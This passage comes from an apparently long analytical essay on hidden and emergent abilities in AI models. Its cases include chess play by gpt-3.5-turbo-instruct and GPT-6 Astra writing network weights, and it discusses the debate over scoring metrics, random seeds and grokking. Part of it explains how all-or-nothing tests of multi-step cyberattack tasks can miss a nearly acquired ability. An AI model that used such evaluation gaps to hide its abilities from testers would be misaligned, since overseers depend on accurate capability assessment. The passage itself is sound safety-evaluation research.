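A case from later that year is closer to an undetected ability. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continued whatever text it received. Users soon found that if they gave it the record of an unfinished chess game in standard notation, it usually supplied a legal and often strong next move. They estimated its Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, at roughly 1,800, the level of a good club player. OpenAI's chat models of the time often made illegal moves.

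A much more specialised model helps to explain how predicting text could produce this skill. *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model* describes a language model trained only to predict the next character in records of chess games. It plays at about 1,500 Elo, and its internal activity represents the position of the pieces and the skill of the players, both of which help predict the next move. If OpenAI's model worked in a similar way, a game record would have been a much better prompt than a question in ordinary English, because it would have shown what kind of text to continue.

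The users needed no new tool, and OpenAI's testers could have typed in the same records. If OpenAI missed the ability, then by the rule above it was undetected rather than added. But OpenAI later disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games by players rated 1,800 or higher. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on similar data, someone at OpenAI may have expected it to play well.

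Either way, the skill was harmless, since ordinary chess programs had been beating world champions for years. The case suggests that a small change in the prompt can reveal a large ability, but it is weaker evidence that such an ability would help a model win an important contest.

### Reading and writing weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three collaborators reported a less familiar ability in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. They gave Astra the weights of small neural networks as lists of numbers, and it named the video game that a network played. Even a specialist would struggle to work out from such a list what a network had learned to do, according to Hindustan Times. Astra could also write working networks from scratch and edit existing ones.

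Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in London spent three days repeating the main experiments. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they asked Astra to write the 20,486 weights of a network that plays *Breakout*, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Astra had to do this in one reply, without running any code. The original researchers' network had scored 517, and the three new ones scored 514, 550 and 307.

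To check whether Astra had remembered a *Breakout* network from its training data, the researchers invented two versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. A network that Astra had written for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these, but the networks it wrote for the new versions averaged 515 on both. In the reading test, Astra named the right game in 12 out of 12 attempts, but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights. These controls are good evidence that Astra was working from the game's rules and the actual weights.

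The ability was also narrower than the first reports suggested. Astra seems to devise a simple program for playing the game and then translate it into weights, most of which it leaves at zero. No such simple program exists for recognising handwritten digits, and Astra's networks identified only about 50 per cent of them correctly. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit identified 82 per cent. When Astra read networks that had learned three new games, it worked out where things were on the board but missed most of the rules.

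Other models had part of the ability earlier. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly guessed. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could identify 28 of 29 networks, but the networks it wrote were weak. Goworek and colleagues point out that outsiders reported the ability before any developer did, and think it may have been a side effect of improving other skills. If OpenAI did not know about the ability, it went undetected for two months after release. But OpenAI may have known and said nothing, and the experiments cannot show which happened.

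Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, objected that the ability probably emerged only because Astra had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. Astra had plenty of earlier work to learn from. Six months before its release, *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on understanding and generating weights. Goworek and colleagues mention Tracr, a 2023 system that translates programs into weights mechanically. They also cite Takehi's group, who observed that Astra used a published analysis method nobody had mentioned to it. The altered versions of *Breakout* show that Astra was not copying a finished network, but it could still have learned the technique from papers.

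Two studies found that Claude models combined calculation with memory. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude had to identify Atari games from networks that took the console's memory as input. It could tell which parts of that memory a network relied on, but it named *Pong* or *Breakout* by matching those parts to a layout it recalled. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a network that sorted pictures into ten classes from a well-known dataset, but he had changed the order of the classes. Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it relied on the usual order. Ahmed did not test Astra, and he says his results do not refute the original report.

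Barez may be right about where the ability came from, but his objection, like Mitchell's reply about Bengali, doesn't show that the developer knew the model had it. It does make the ability look easier to forecast, because a developer could search its training data for specialised techniques and test whether the model has learned them.

One of the original experiments also produced a surprise about a second model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Astra's edits raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. According to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Qwen had repeated itself until it ran out of space in 85 of 96 trial answers. Astra used code and a limited number of trial runs to find the cause, then changed 0.016 per cent of the weights. Similar edits to a model that rarely repeated itself raised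 its score only from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent, so the researchers concluded that the method removes obstacles to an existing ability and may not be able to create a new one.

Some of the ability that the new tool seemed to add to the finished Qwen model may already have been there, undetected. Goworek and colleagues cite a finding that the tool's large gain shrinks sharply under different sampling settings, which control how a program chooses each token from the model's probabilities. Users might therefore have got much of the improvement by changing a setting.

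### Could a model have abilities that no person has?

Barez's explanation fits a more general argument that would limit how surprising a language model can be. In *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, Nolfi (2023) notes that models acquire many skills indirectly, because the skills help them predict text. For example, to predict what a character in a story will say next, a model has to infer what the character knows and wants. Nolfi argues that human minds shaped human language, so human abilities should be enough to understand it. He concludes that a model trained to predict human text would probably not develop "alien abilities", meaning abilities unknown to humankind.

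He presents this as a hypothesis about the full set of abilities that models could acquire. Researchers may still be unable to predict which of them will appear in a model of a given size. He also doesn't rule out superhuman performance, since a model can combine the knowledge of many people and take in thousands of words at once without forgetting any. He cites a network that learned several Atari games by imitating a different player for each, and outperformed some of those players.

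Given these concessions, Nolfi's limit would rule out few of the abilities that premise 2 requires. People negotiate, persuade and break into computers, and a system could win contests by doing these things better than anyone else.

His reasoning is also weaker for text that does not simply express human thought. Training data can include protein sequences and instrument readings, and predicting those may require learning regularities that nobody has noticed. A developer trying to list a model's abilities has to consider everything in the data, even though Nolfi could reply that a protein sequence isn't human language.

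Reinforcement learning poses a larger problem for Nolfi's argument. Nolfi contrasts language models with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero varied its moves, came to favour those that led to wins, and discovered strategies that people had not known. He writes that language models learn passively, not by trial and error. That describes pretraining, but through reinforcement learning a model can come to favour methods that never appeared in any text, so his argument no longer covers all of training.

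AlphaZero found new strategies for a game that people already played, much as AlphaGo had with its 37th move, so it is not an example of an alien ability. The ability to write weights is a better test, because Goworek and colleagues suspect that it came from reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Their indirect evidence is that Astra and two earlier OpenAI models divide text into the same number of tokens. This suggests that all three share a base model but had different further training, though OpenAI could have trained a new base model with the old vocabulary.

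If they are right, reinforcement learning produced a skill that few people have ever tried to practise by hand. But researchers had already worked out how to turn programs into weights, so the skill was known to humankind and the case is consistent with Nolfi's limit. The limit would still be little help to a tester, who would have to check for every technique that even a handful of specialists had published.

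## Sudden jumps in ability as models grow

Testers can often predict what a large model will be able to do from the abilities of smaller ones. But in 2022 researchers reported dozens of abilities that seemed to be missing from small models and then appeared in large ones. Others soon replied that most of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. The dispute bears on premise 1, that developers do not know every ability of their models, because a developer who extrapolates from small models will miss an ability that appears suddenly.

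The original reports concern models built between 2020 and 2022, when adding two three-digit numbers was still a serious test for a language model. Researchers have continued to debate what the reports showed, using newer and often much smaller models.

### The first reports

A large model's loss is predictable, but its particular abilities may not be. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent.

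The second example was Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. Every Gopher model under 6 billion weights scored below 30 per cent, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60 per cent. The third example is weaker because the larger model still failed most of the time. When a Google model that wrote computer programs grew from 68 to 138 billion weights, the share of its programs that worked rose from 6 to 13 per cent.

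Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's loss to a seasonal average, which forecasters can predict, and a single ability to the daily weather, which is much harder to predict. They thought this combination encouraged developers to build models whose effects they could not foresee, because a company can predict from the loss curve that spending more will produce a better model, but not what the model will be better at. Their examples were harmless, but they warned that a harmful ability could also appear in a large model after researchers had found no sign of it in smaller ones.

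They also described how developers can be unaware of what their system can do for reasons unrelated to the model's size. The makers of *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game, had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject. Even if the makers had perfectly forecast GPT-3's abilities, they would not have known from that how much of the model their game exposed.

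*Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava et al., 2022) presented a much larger set of tests the same year. Called BIG-bench, it has 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions in the paper's published version. Most tasks on which models improved gradually depended on knowledge or memory. Tasks with a "breakthrough" at some size often had several steps, or scoring rules that the researchers called brittle metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) recounts that the sudden leaps disappeared when the BIG-bench researchers gave partial credit, so people suspected the scoring from the beginning.

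Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the usual definition of emergent abilities, those that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On a chart of score against size, such an ability stays near the level of guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above it. Their paper lists 137 examples. Three of them, with the amount of training measured in arithmetic operations, look like this:

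| Test | Near chance | Clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | Smaller versions of GPT-3 and of Google's LaMDA | GPT-3 with 13 billion weights (2 × 10²² operations); LaMDA with 68 billion (10²³) |
| MMLU | GPT-3, Gopher and DeepMind's Chinchilla at about 10 billion weights or fewer (10²²) | The same families at 70 to 280 billion (3 to 5 × 10²³) |
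| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | GPT-3 and Chinchilla at their largest (about 5 × 10²³) | PaLM with 540 billion weights (2.5 × 10²⁴) |

The Word in Context test is the most instructive of these, because experts drew the wrong conclusion when larger models did not improve on it. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be at fault, and proposed a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3. The version with 62 billion weights also failed, but the one with 540 billion succeeded.

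Techniques for improving a model's performance could also be emergent. Asking a model to reason step by step beat an ordinary prompt only at around 100 billion weights. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved one with about 100 billion. A team that tried either technique on a small model would have had good reason to drop it, and would then have underestimated what a large model could do.

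Wei and colleagues thought that the same ability could appear at different sizes in different models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion weights scored above chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, perhaps because Google had trained PaLM on better data. Developers therefore can't assume that a model is safe just because it is smaller than the first model that showed a dangerous ability.

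### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

The best-known objection is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). It argued that a model's score can jump while the model improves smoothly, if the test gives no credit for nearly correct answers.

Their derivation starts from the smooth part. Suppose that the model's loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law in $N$, the number of weights:

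$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative, so a larger $N$ gives a smaller loss. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of getting one token right is

$$p = e^{-\text{loss}(N)}$$

which climbs gently towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has $L$ tokens and the test counts it as correct only if every one of them is right. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, it gets the first two right with probability $p \times p$, the first three with $p \times p \times p$, and the whole answer with probability

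$$P(\text{whole answer right}) = p^{L}$$

A test that counts wrong tokens gives a very different picture, because the expected number of mistakes is only $L(1-p)$, which falls in a straight line as $p$ rises. For an answer with ten parts, the two compare as follows:

| Chance of getting each part right | Expected mistakes in ten parts | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
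| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column shows that the model had already eliminated more than half of its mistakes by the time it reached about 0.8. Someone who sees only the right-hand column will think it could hardly do the task before then.

The assumption of independence is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, though they found that the formula still gave curves of the right shape. When adding numbers, for example, a model that forgets to carry may get several digits wrong together. When mistakes cluster like this, more answers are entirely correct than $p^L$ predicts. In the extreme case, where the parts of an answer are either all right or all wrong, the whole answer is right with probability $p$ and the exaggeration disappears.

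Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in a different way, since each question has only one part to get right. A model usually gets a point if it gives the correct option the highest probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which an underlying score grows with the logarithm of the model's size, but the test records a success only when that score passes a threshold. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 28 per cent and the most likely wrong option 32 per cent, while a larger model gives them 34 and 30. The probabilities have barely changed, but the grade on the question goes from 0 to 1. For the average over a whole exam to jump, though, many questions would have to cross the threshold at about the same model size, and the threshold alone doesn't explain why they would.

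A test with too few questions makes the jump look even sharper. At $p = 0.5$, a model gets about one ten-part answer in a thousand right. On a test of 100 questions it will score zero about nine times in ten, and its developer may conclude that it lacks the ability. On a test of 10,000 questions it would get about ten right. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues could use four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many weights as the next largest. With no measurements between those two sizes, a smooth improvement could easily look like a sudden jump.

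### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first asked the four GPT-3 models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy rose sharply at the largest size when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each one. By that measure the models improved smoothly. When they kept the all-or-nothing rule but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts.

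For BIG-bench they had to work mostly from published results. They used a score that the benchmark's creators had devised, which compares a model family's total improvement with the typical improvement from one size to the next:

$$\text{emergence score} = \pm\frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\left[(y_i - y_{i-1})^2\right]}}$$

Each $y_i$ is the result for one model size, in order of size, and the sign is negative if performance gets worse. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics gave a high score. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in Wei's hand-compiled list appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact match with the right answer.

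That concentration is suggestive, but it would be stronger evidence if we knew how often researchers had used those two metrics overall. Berti and colleagues also object to the cut-off for a high emergence score, which they put at 100. Four models that get 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent have a score of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. A family that gets 1, 1.5, 2 and 60 per cent scores 118. The cut-off therefore selects families whose smaller models perform almost the same, and misses a large jump that follows a modest rise.

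In a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues used LaMDA, whose answers were public. Its sudden jumps on tasks graded as multiple choice vanished when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. Berti and colleagues count three such tasks, and note that one of them had not shown a jump under the original metric either.

Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created apparent jumps in networks that handle images, where no one had reported any, by inventing suitable metrics. In one test, networks compressed small photographs and reconstructed them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the pictures whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that recognised handwritten characters improved steadily when scored on single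 characters, but seemed to leap when they had to get every character in a set right.

These experiments clearly show that the choice of metric can produce an apparent jump, but not that it produced every jump in the literature. Schaeffer and colleagues write that they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models. They add that some of the reported cases may be luck. BIG-bench had at least 220 tasks at the time, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families. That makes nearly 90,000 combinations (they give about a million, apparently by mistake), and a few would probably look like jumps by chance.

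Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish two parts of the worry about larger models: how sharp the jumps in ability are and how unpredictable they are. Their result makes some jumps more predictable for a developer who knows what to measure, but jumps in all-or-nothing performance remain just as sharp. Popular accounts were less careful. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), for example, suggested that the paper could perhaps end the worry about unpredictable larger models.

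### Tasks that really are all or nothing

Many tasks give no partial credit. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a thief who opens nine of ten locks gets nothing. If a task has $L$ steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, then $p^L$ is the actual success rate and not a quirk of the scoring.

One simulated cyberattack that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test models has 32 steps. A model that completes each step of a chain this long with probability 0.90 finishes it about 3 per cent of the time. At 0.97 it finishes about 38 per cent of the time, and at 0.99 about 72 per cent. An improvement of nine percentage points per step might look unremarkable on a chart, but it turns a system that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. For small changes, a 1 per cent relative increase in the per-step probability $p$ raises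 the success rate by about $L$ per cent, where $L$ is the number of steps, so longer chains have steeper curves.

Real attempts differ from this model, mostly in ways that help the system. Suppose the system can tell when a step has failed and gets one more try, independent of the first. A step with a success rate of 0.90 then fails only if both tries fail, so its success rate rises to $1 - 0.1^2$, or 0.99. This raises the success rate of the whole chain from 3 per cent to 72 per cent without any change to the weights. But some steps allow no second try. For example, a failed login may lock the account or alert a guard.

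The all-or-nothing score is usually the relevant one for the contests in premise 2, where a large ability helps a system win against people. A trading firm, for example, cares whether its model's trade makes money, not how many digits of a calculation the model gets right. A system can therefore improve smoothly at each part of a task and still suddenly start beating people at the whole task.

### Jumps under smoother scores

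Wei and colleagues considered whether scoring methods could explain the sudden jumps before Schaeffer and colleagues developed the idea. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved as small models grew, even while the usual score stayed flat. But they called missing partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation" because it didn't explain why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly improved, and because abilities also seemed to emerge on tasks where the model only had to choose between categories. The evidence from those tasks is weaker now that Schaeffer and colleagues have shown how multiple-choice grading can exaggerate a change.

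Berti and colleagues are more critical of the mirage argument. The right answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has made only one mistake by token edit distance, but its answer is off by 7,000. This is a fair criticism of edit distance as a measure of arithmetic skill. It weakens the argument about prediction less, because a score that is useless for grading answers can still provide early evidence that a model is getting closer to answering correctly.

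They also cite tasks that jumped even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic, naming chemical elements and translating French into English. The evidence for translation depends partly on BLEU, a metric that compares short runs of words in a translation with those in a reference version. An appendix by Schaeffer and colleagues shows that BLEU can itself produce sudden jumps, even though it gives partial credit. In the usual version, a translation that shares no four-word run with the reference scores zero, however many single words match. The translation example is therefore weaker evidence of a sudden jump in ability than it seems.

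Better evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the three main ones, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, on 12 sets of questions about every 43 billion tokens during training. On eight sets, scores rose from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a collection of mathematical word problems in English and in Chinese), the models did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2. Models of different sizes began to improve at the same loss, so size seemed to matter only because larger models reach a lower loss.

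Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss was about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, which might look like the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. For one question with options $j$, the score is

$$B = \sum_{j}(y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the model's probability for option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25 per cent scores $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. A model that knows nothing but puts 70 per cent on an option at random, and 10 per cent on each of the others, averages 1.02. It can get from 1.02 to 0.75 just by becoming less sure of itself. Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75, so the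 early improvement did not show that they had learned any answers.

The threshold is a bend in the curve rather than a cliff, since performance climbs gradually once the loss is below 2.2. But nobody could have extrapolated the climb from the flat part. In symbols, if the loss depends on the number of weights as $L(N) = E + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $E$ is again the irreducible loss, and the ability begins to appear below a loss of $\eta$, then the smallest model that shows it has

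$$N = N_0\,(\eta - E)^{-1/\alpha}$$

weights. This looks like a recipe for prediction, but it is very sensitive to $\eta$. With invented values of $E = 1.7$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a threshold of 2.2 gives $N = 1{,}024\,N_0$, and a threshold of 2.1 gives about $9{,}500\,N_0$. An error of 0.1 in the threshold changes the answer ninefold, and the developer can't measure the threshold at all until some model has passed it.

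The 2.2 figure also applies only to models with the same tokens and training text. The researchers don't claim that more thresholds exist at lower losses. Some of the effect on the two exams might come from models learning to answer in the required format, but this explains the results on the word problems less well because they aren't multiple choice.

Another experiment suggests why an ability might have a threshold in the loss itself. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Gu and colleagues mixed a small collection of invented biographies into a large amount of ordinary web text. Below a certain share of biographies, a model of a given size memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above that share, or with a larger model, it began to learn them. The change was sharp even in the loss on held-out data, which is a continuous measure.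 Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the loss most, so a small model doesn't learn a rare subject that a larger one has room for. If that holds for real specialist literature, tests of a small model could reveal very little about what a large one has learned from the same data.

### When the same training gives different results

Most of this evidence comes from comparing one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if researchers trained many models at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

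In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could extend what it had learned to the longer numbers and a group that could not, with few networks in between. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of networks that succeeded and the average score of the successful ones both rose gradually over most of the range.

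A single series of models can therefore mislead in either direction. Suppose the chance of success is 20 per cent at one size, 50 per cent at the next and 80 per cent at the one after. A researcher who trains one network at each size may get two failures and then a success, and report a sudden jump in ability. Averages hide the split between networks that succeed and networks that fail. If half score 90 and half score 0, the average is 45, though no network scored near that. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that one random seed produced a dramatic jump and another produced nearly a straight line, even though the data and settings were the same.

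To check whether the two groups were an artefact of scoring, each answer was scored by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, instead of by whether the whole answer was right. The two groups remained. This is strong evidence, at least for these small networks, against the claim that a continuous metric always smooths out a jump.

Training a large model even once is expensive, so for a more realistic test the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion weights, replaced some of its last weights with random ones and continued training it. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news articles and MMLU questions. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, nearly every copy scored close to zero. With 10 per cent, some copies stayed near zero and the rest scored 25 per cent or more. With more than 20 per cent, every copy scored around 25 per cent or more. A version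 with 1.5 billion weights reliably reached that score with only 10 per cent MMLU questions.

The copies split mostly by whether they had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, which is a more basic skill than knowing law or chemistry. A third experiment found something closer to a difference in understanding. The researchers trained small networks to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The examples fitted both the real rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. The researchers then tested the networks on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Most of the six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some had learned the simpler rule and scored 0.

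The strongest evidence against using the loss as a warning comes from the reinitialised Qwen models. Across the 80 runs, the distribution of their training loss had a single smooth peak, but their MMLU scores fell into clusters. A developer looking only at the loss could not have told which copies had acquired the skill. The clusters also show that chance differences between runs can decide whether a network has an ability at all.

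A model must still reach a minimum size to gain an ability. One-layer networks never learned to add the longer numbers, and a group of successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks were deep enough, well before most runs succeeded. The first model reported to have an ability may therefore be much larger than the smallest one that could have had it.

A study of thousands of models points to gradual change, and Zhao's result helps reconcile it with the jumps. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six tests from a public leaderboard, and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the tests. Performance rose and sometimes fell as models grew, and gains became hard to predict beyond about 7 billion weights on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones. But the models came from many developers, who used different data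 and methods. If individual models jump at different sizes, the average over all of them will still rise smoothly.

### The dispute in 2026

The strong version of each position now has less support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability published in November, finds that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in networks' internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), published in October, still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. It illustrates the objection with arithmetic curves from Schaeffer and colleagues, and readers who relied on that account alone would miss most of the later evidence.

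Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), whose view Berti and colleagues largely adopt, argue that neither a smooth rise in scores nor a sudden one can show whether an ability is emergent in the sense used in physics and biology. They say this requires finding a new and simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. By this standard, most of Wei's 137 abilities are still untested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) takes a step in this direction by looking for breaks that occur together in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, though these describe a model's output more than its mechanism.

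This is a good standard for a scientific claim about emergence, but an ability that fails it can still surprise a developer. If a model became able to break into a bank's computers by getting slightly better at each of 32 steps, Krakauer and colleagues might not call the ability emergent, but it would be just as dangerous to the bank.

### What a developer could watch

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a particular task, its developer can get some warning by scoring each step separately. A model that completes each of 32 steps with probability 0.80 finishes the chain less than once in a thousand attempts, and at 0.90 it finishes about 3 per cent of the time. A small test could show no successes at either level, but the step scores would show a clear rise. A developer who expected 0.97 from the next model could then predict a success rate of 38 per cent. Small errors in the expected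 step score would change that prediction greatly, since a true figure between 0.95 and 0.99 would give a success rate between 19 and 72 per cent. Someone must also have chosen the task and divided it into steps, so the method gives no warning of an ability that nobody has thought to test. Methods for predicting abilities before training have had mixed success in improving on this.

The thresholds that Du and colleagues found require a different precaution. When models score no better than guessing, developers can't tell from the scores how close the models are to gaining the ability, so they can't safely infer from ten failures that the eleventh model will fail too. Testing copies of the model throughout training would show the score rising soon after the rise began. Making each model only modestly larger than the last would also help, since the 26-fold gap between GPT-3's two largest available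 versions was wide enough for an ability to appear without warning.

Zhao's results suggest training several small models at each size and reporting the share that succeed. A rise in that share from 5 to 15 to 30 per cent would be a useful early sign, even while a typical run still failed. At the largest sizes, a company can usually afford only one run and can't know beforehand whether it will succeed. It also can't assume that test results will still hold if it retrains the model with a different seed.

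Testing the finished model can correct a bad forecast, and a large jump is in some ways easier to notice than a slow improvement. But an all-or-nothing test can miss an ability that is almost there. If a task has 32 steps and a model completes each with probability 0.90, testers who run the task ten times have about a 70 per cent chance of seeing no successes. They might then record that the model can't do the task, although it would succeed in most attempts if it had one extra try at each step.

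## How an ability can appear abruptly during training

An ability can also appear suddenly while a single model is training. Researchers who looked inside small networks that had learned this way found that the networks had often been developing the ability long before their test scores rose. If large models behave similarly, developers could measure a model's internals to detect an emerging ability they would otherwise miss. That would weaken premise 1, that developers do not know every ability their models have.

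Most of these experiments use tiny networks and artificial tasks, because researchers can work out exactly what such a network is doing. Far fewer studies have looked for the same abrupt change in large language models.

### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a network with about 400,000 weights to divide numbers modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which the numbers return to 0 after 96, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on half of all possible divisions and tested it on the other half.

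After fewer than 1,000 training steps, the network got almost all the training divisions right. It improved very little on the test divisions until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get almost all of them right. The researchers called this delayed and sudden improvement grokking. Most developers would have stopped training long before, because the loss on the test divisions got worse from about step 100 to step 100,000, which is normally a sign that a network is only memorising.

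The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. In another task, the network had to combine rearrangements of five objects. When it trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the examples, removing one percentage point of the data made the typical wait 40 to 50 per cent longer. With plenty of data, scores on the training and test examples rose more or less together. Some operations were too hard for the network, and it only memorised the training examples.

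In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers can do both by controlling how large the weights are at the start. So the long delay depends partly on how people set up the training.

### The method that formed before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a similar network did its sums. It had learned to add numbers modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network had come to treat each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers meant turning through one angle and then the other. In simplified form, it gave each possible answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$ a score of

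$$S(c) = \sum_{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

and chose the answer with the highest score. The sum runs over five values of $k$, called frequencies, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in this network. For the right answer every cosine is 1, so the score is 5. For an answer that is too high by one, the five cosines add up to about −2. When the researchers removed these frequencies from the network's output, it did no better than guessing. When they removed the other 95 per cent, it did slightly better than before.

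Because the researchers knew the method, they could go back to saved copies of the network and use two measures to track how much of the method each copy already had. The restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five frequencies, so it falls as the general method forms. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

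For the first 1,400 passes through the training examples, the network only memorised them. Over the next 8,000 passes, the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, although the ordinary loss stayed flat on both the training and the test examples. The general method was already in place when the test loss dropped suddenly, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as training removed what remained of the memorised answers.

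Training could clear away the memorised answers because of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight a little at each step. The general method needs smaller weights than a table of memorised answers, so weight decay favours it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes later work by Varma and colleagues, who treated grokking as a competition between the general method and memorisation. From this they correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked goes back to memorising if it then trains on too little data. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues had switched it off for their million-step example, although Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking without it or some similar pressure on the network.

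### Hidden progress without memorising

A network can also improve abruptly when it cannot memorise its training examples. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a parity problem. Each network received strings of random bits, such as 50 zeros and ones, and had to determine whether the number of ones among a few particular bits, such as three of the 50, was odd or even. The networks got new examples at every step, so they could not succeed by remembering old ones.

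Accuracy doesn't show progress on this task, because finding two of the three bits gives no better accuracy than guessing. In most of the designs tested, the networks stayed at chance accuracy for a long time and then improved rapidly. None of a million runs found the answer early, whereas a random search would have done so in some of them.

The paper's simplest network shows why steady progress can lead to a jump. Its output is a product of $k$ sums, one for each relevant bit, so the growth of each relevant weight depends on the size of the others. If they all start out equal, each one grows as

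$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{\,k-1}$$

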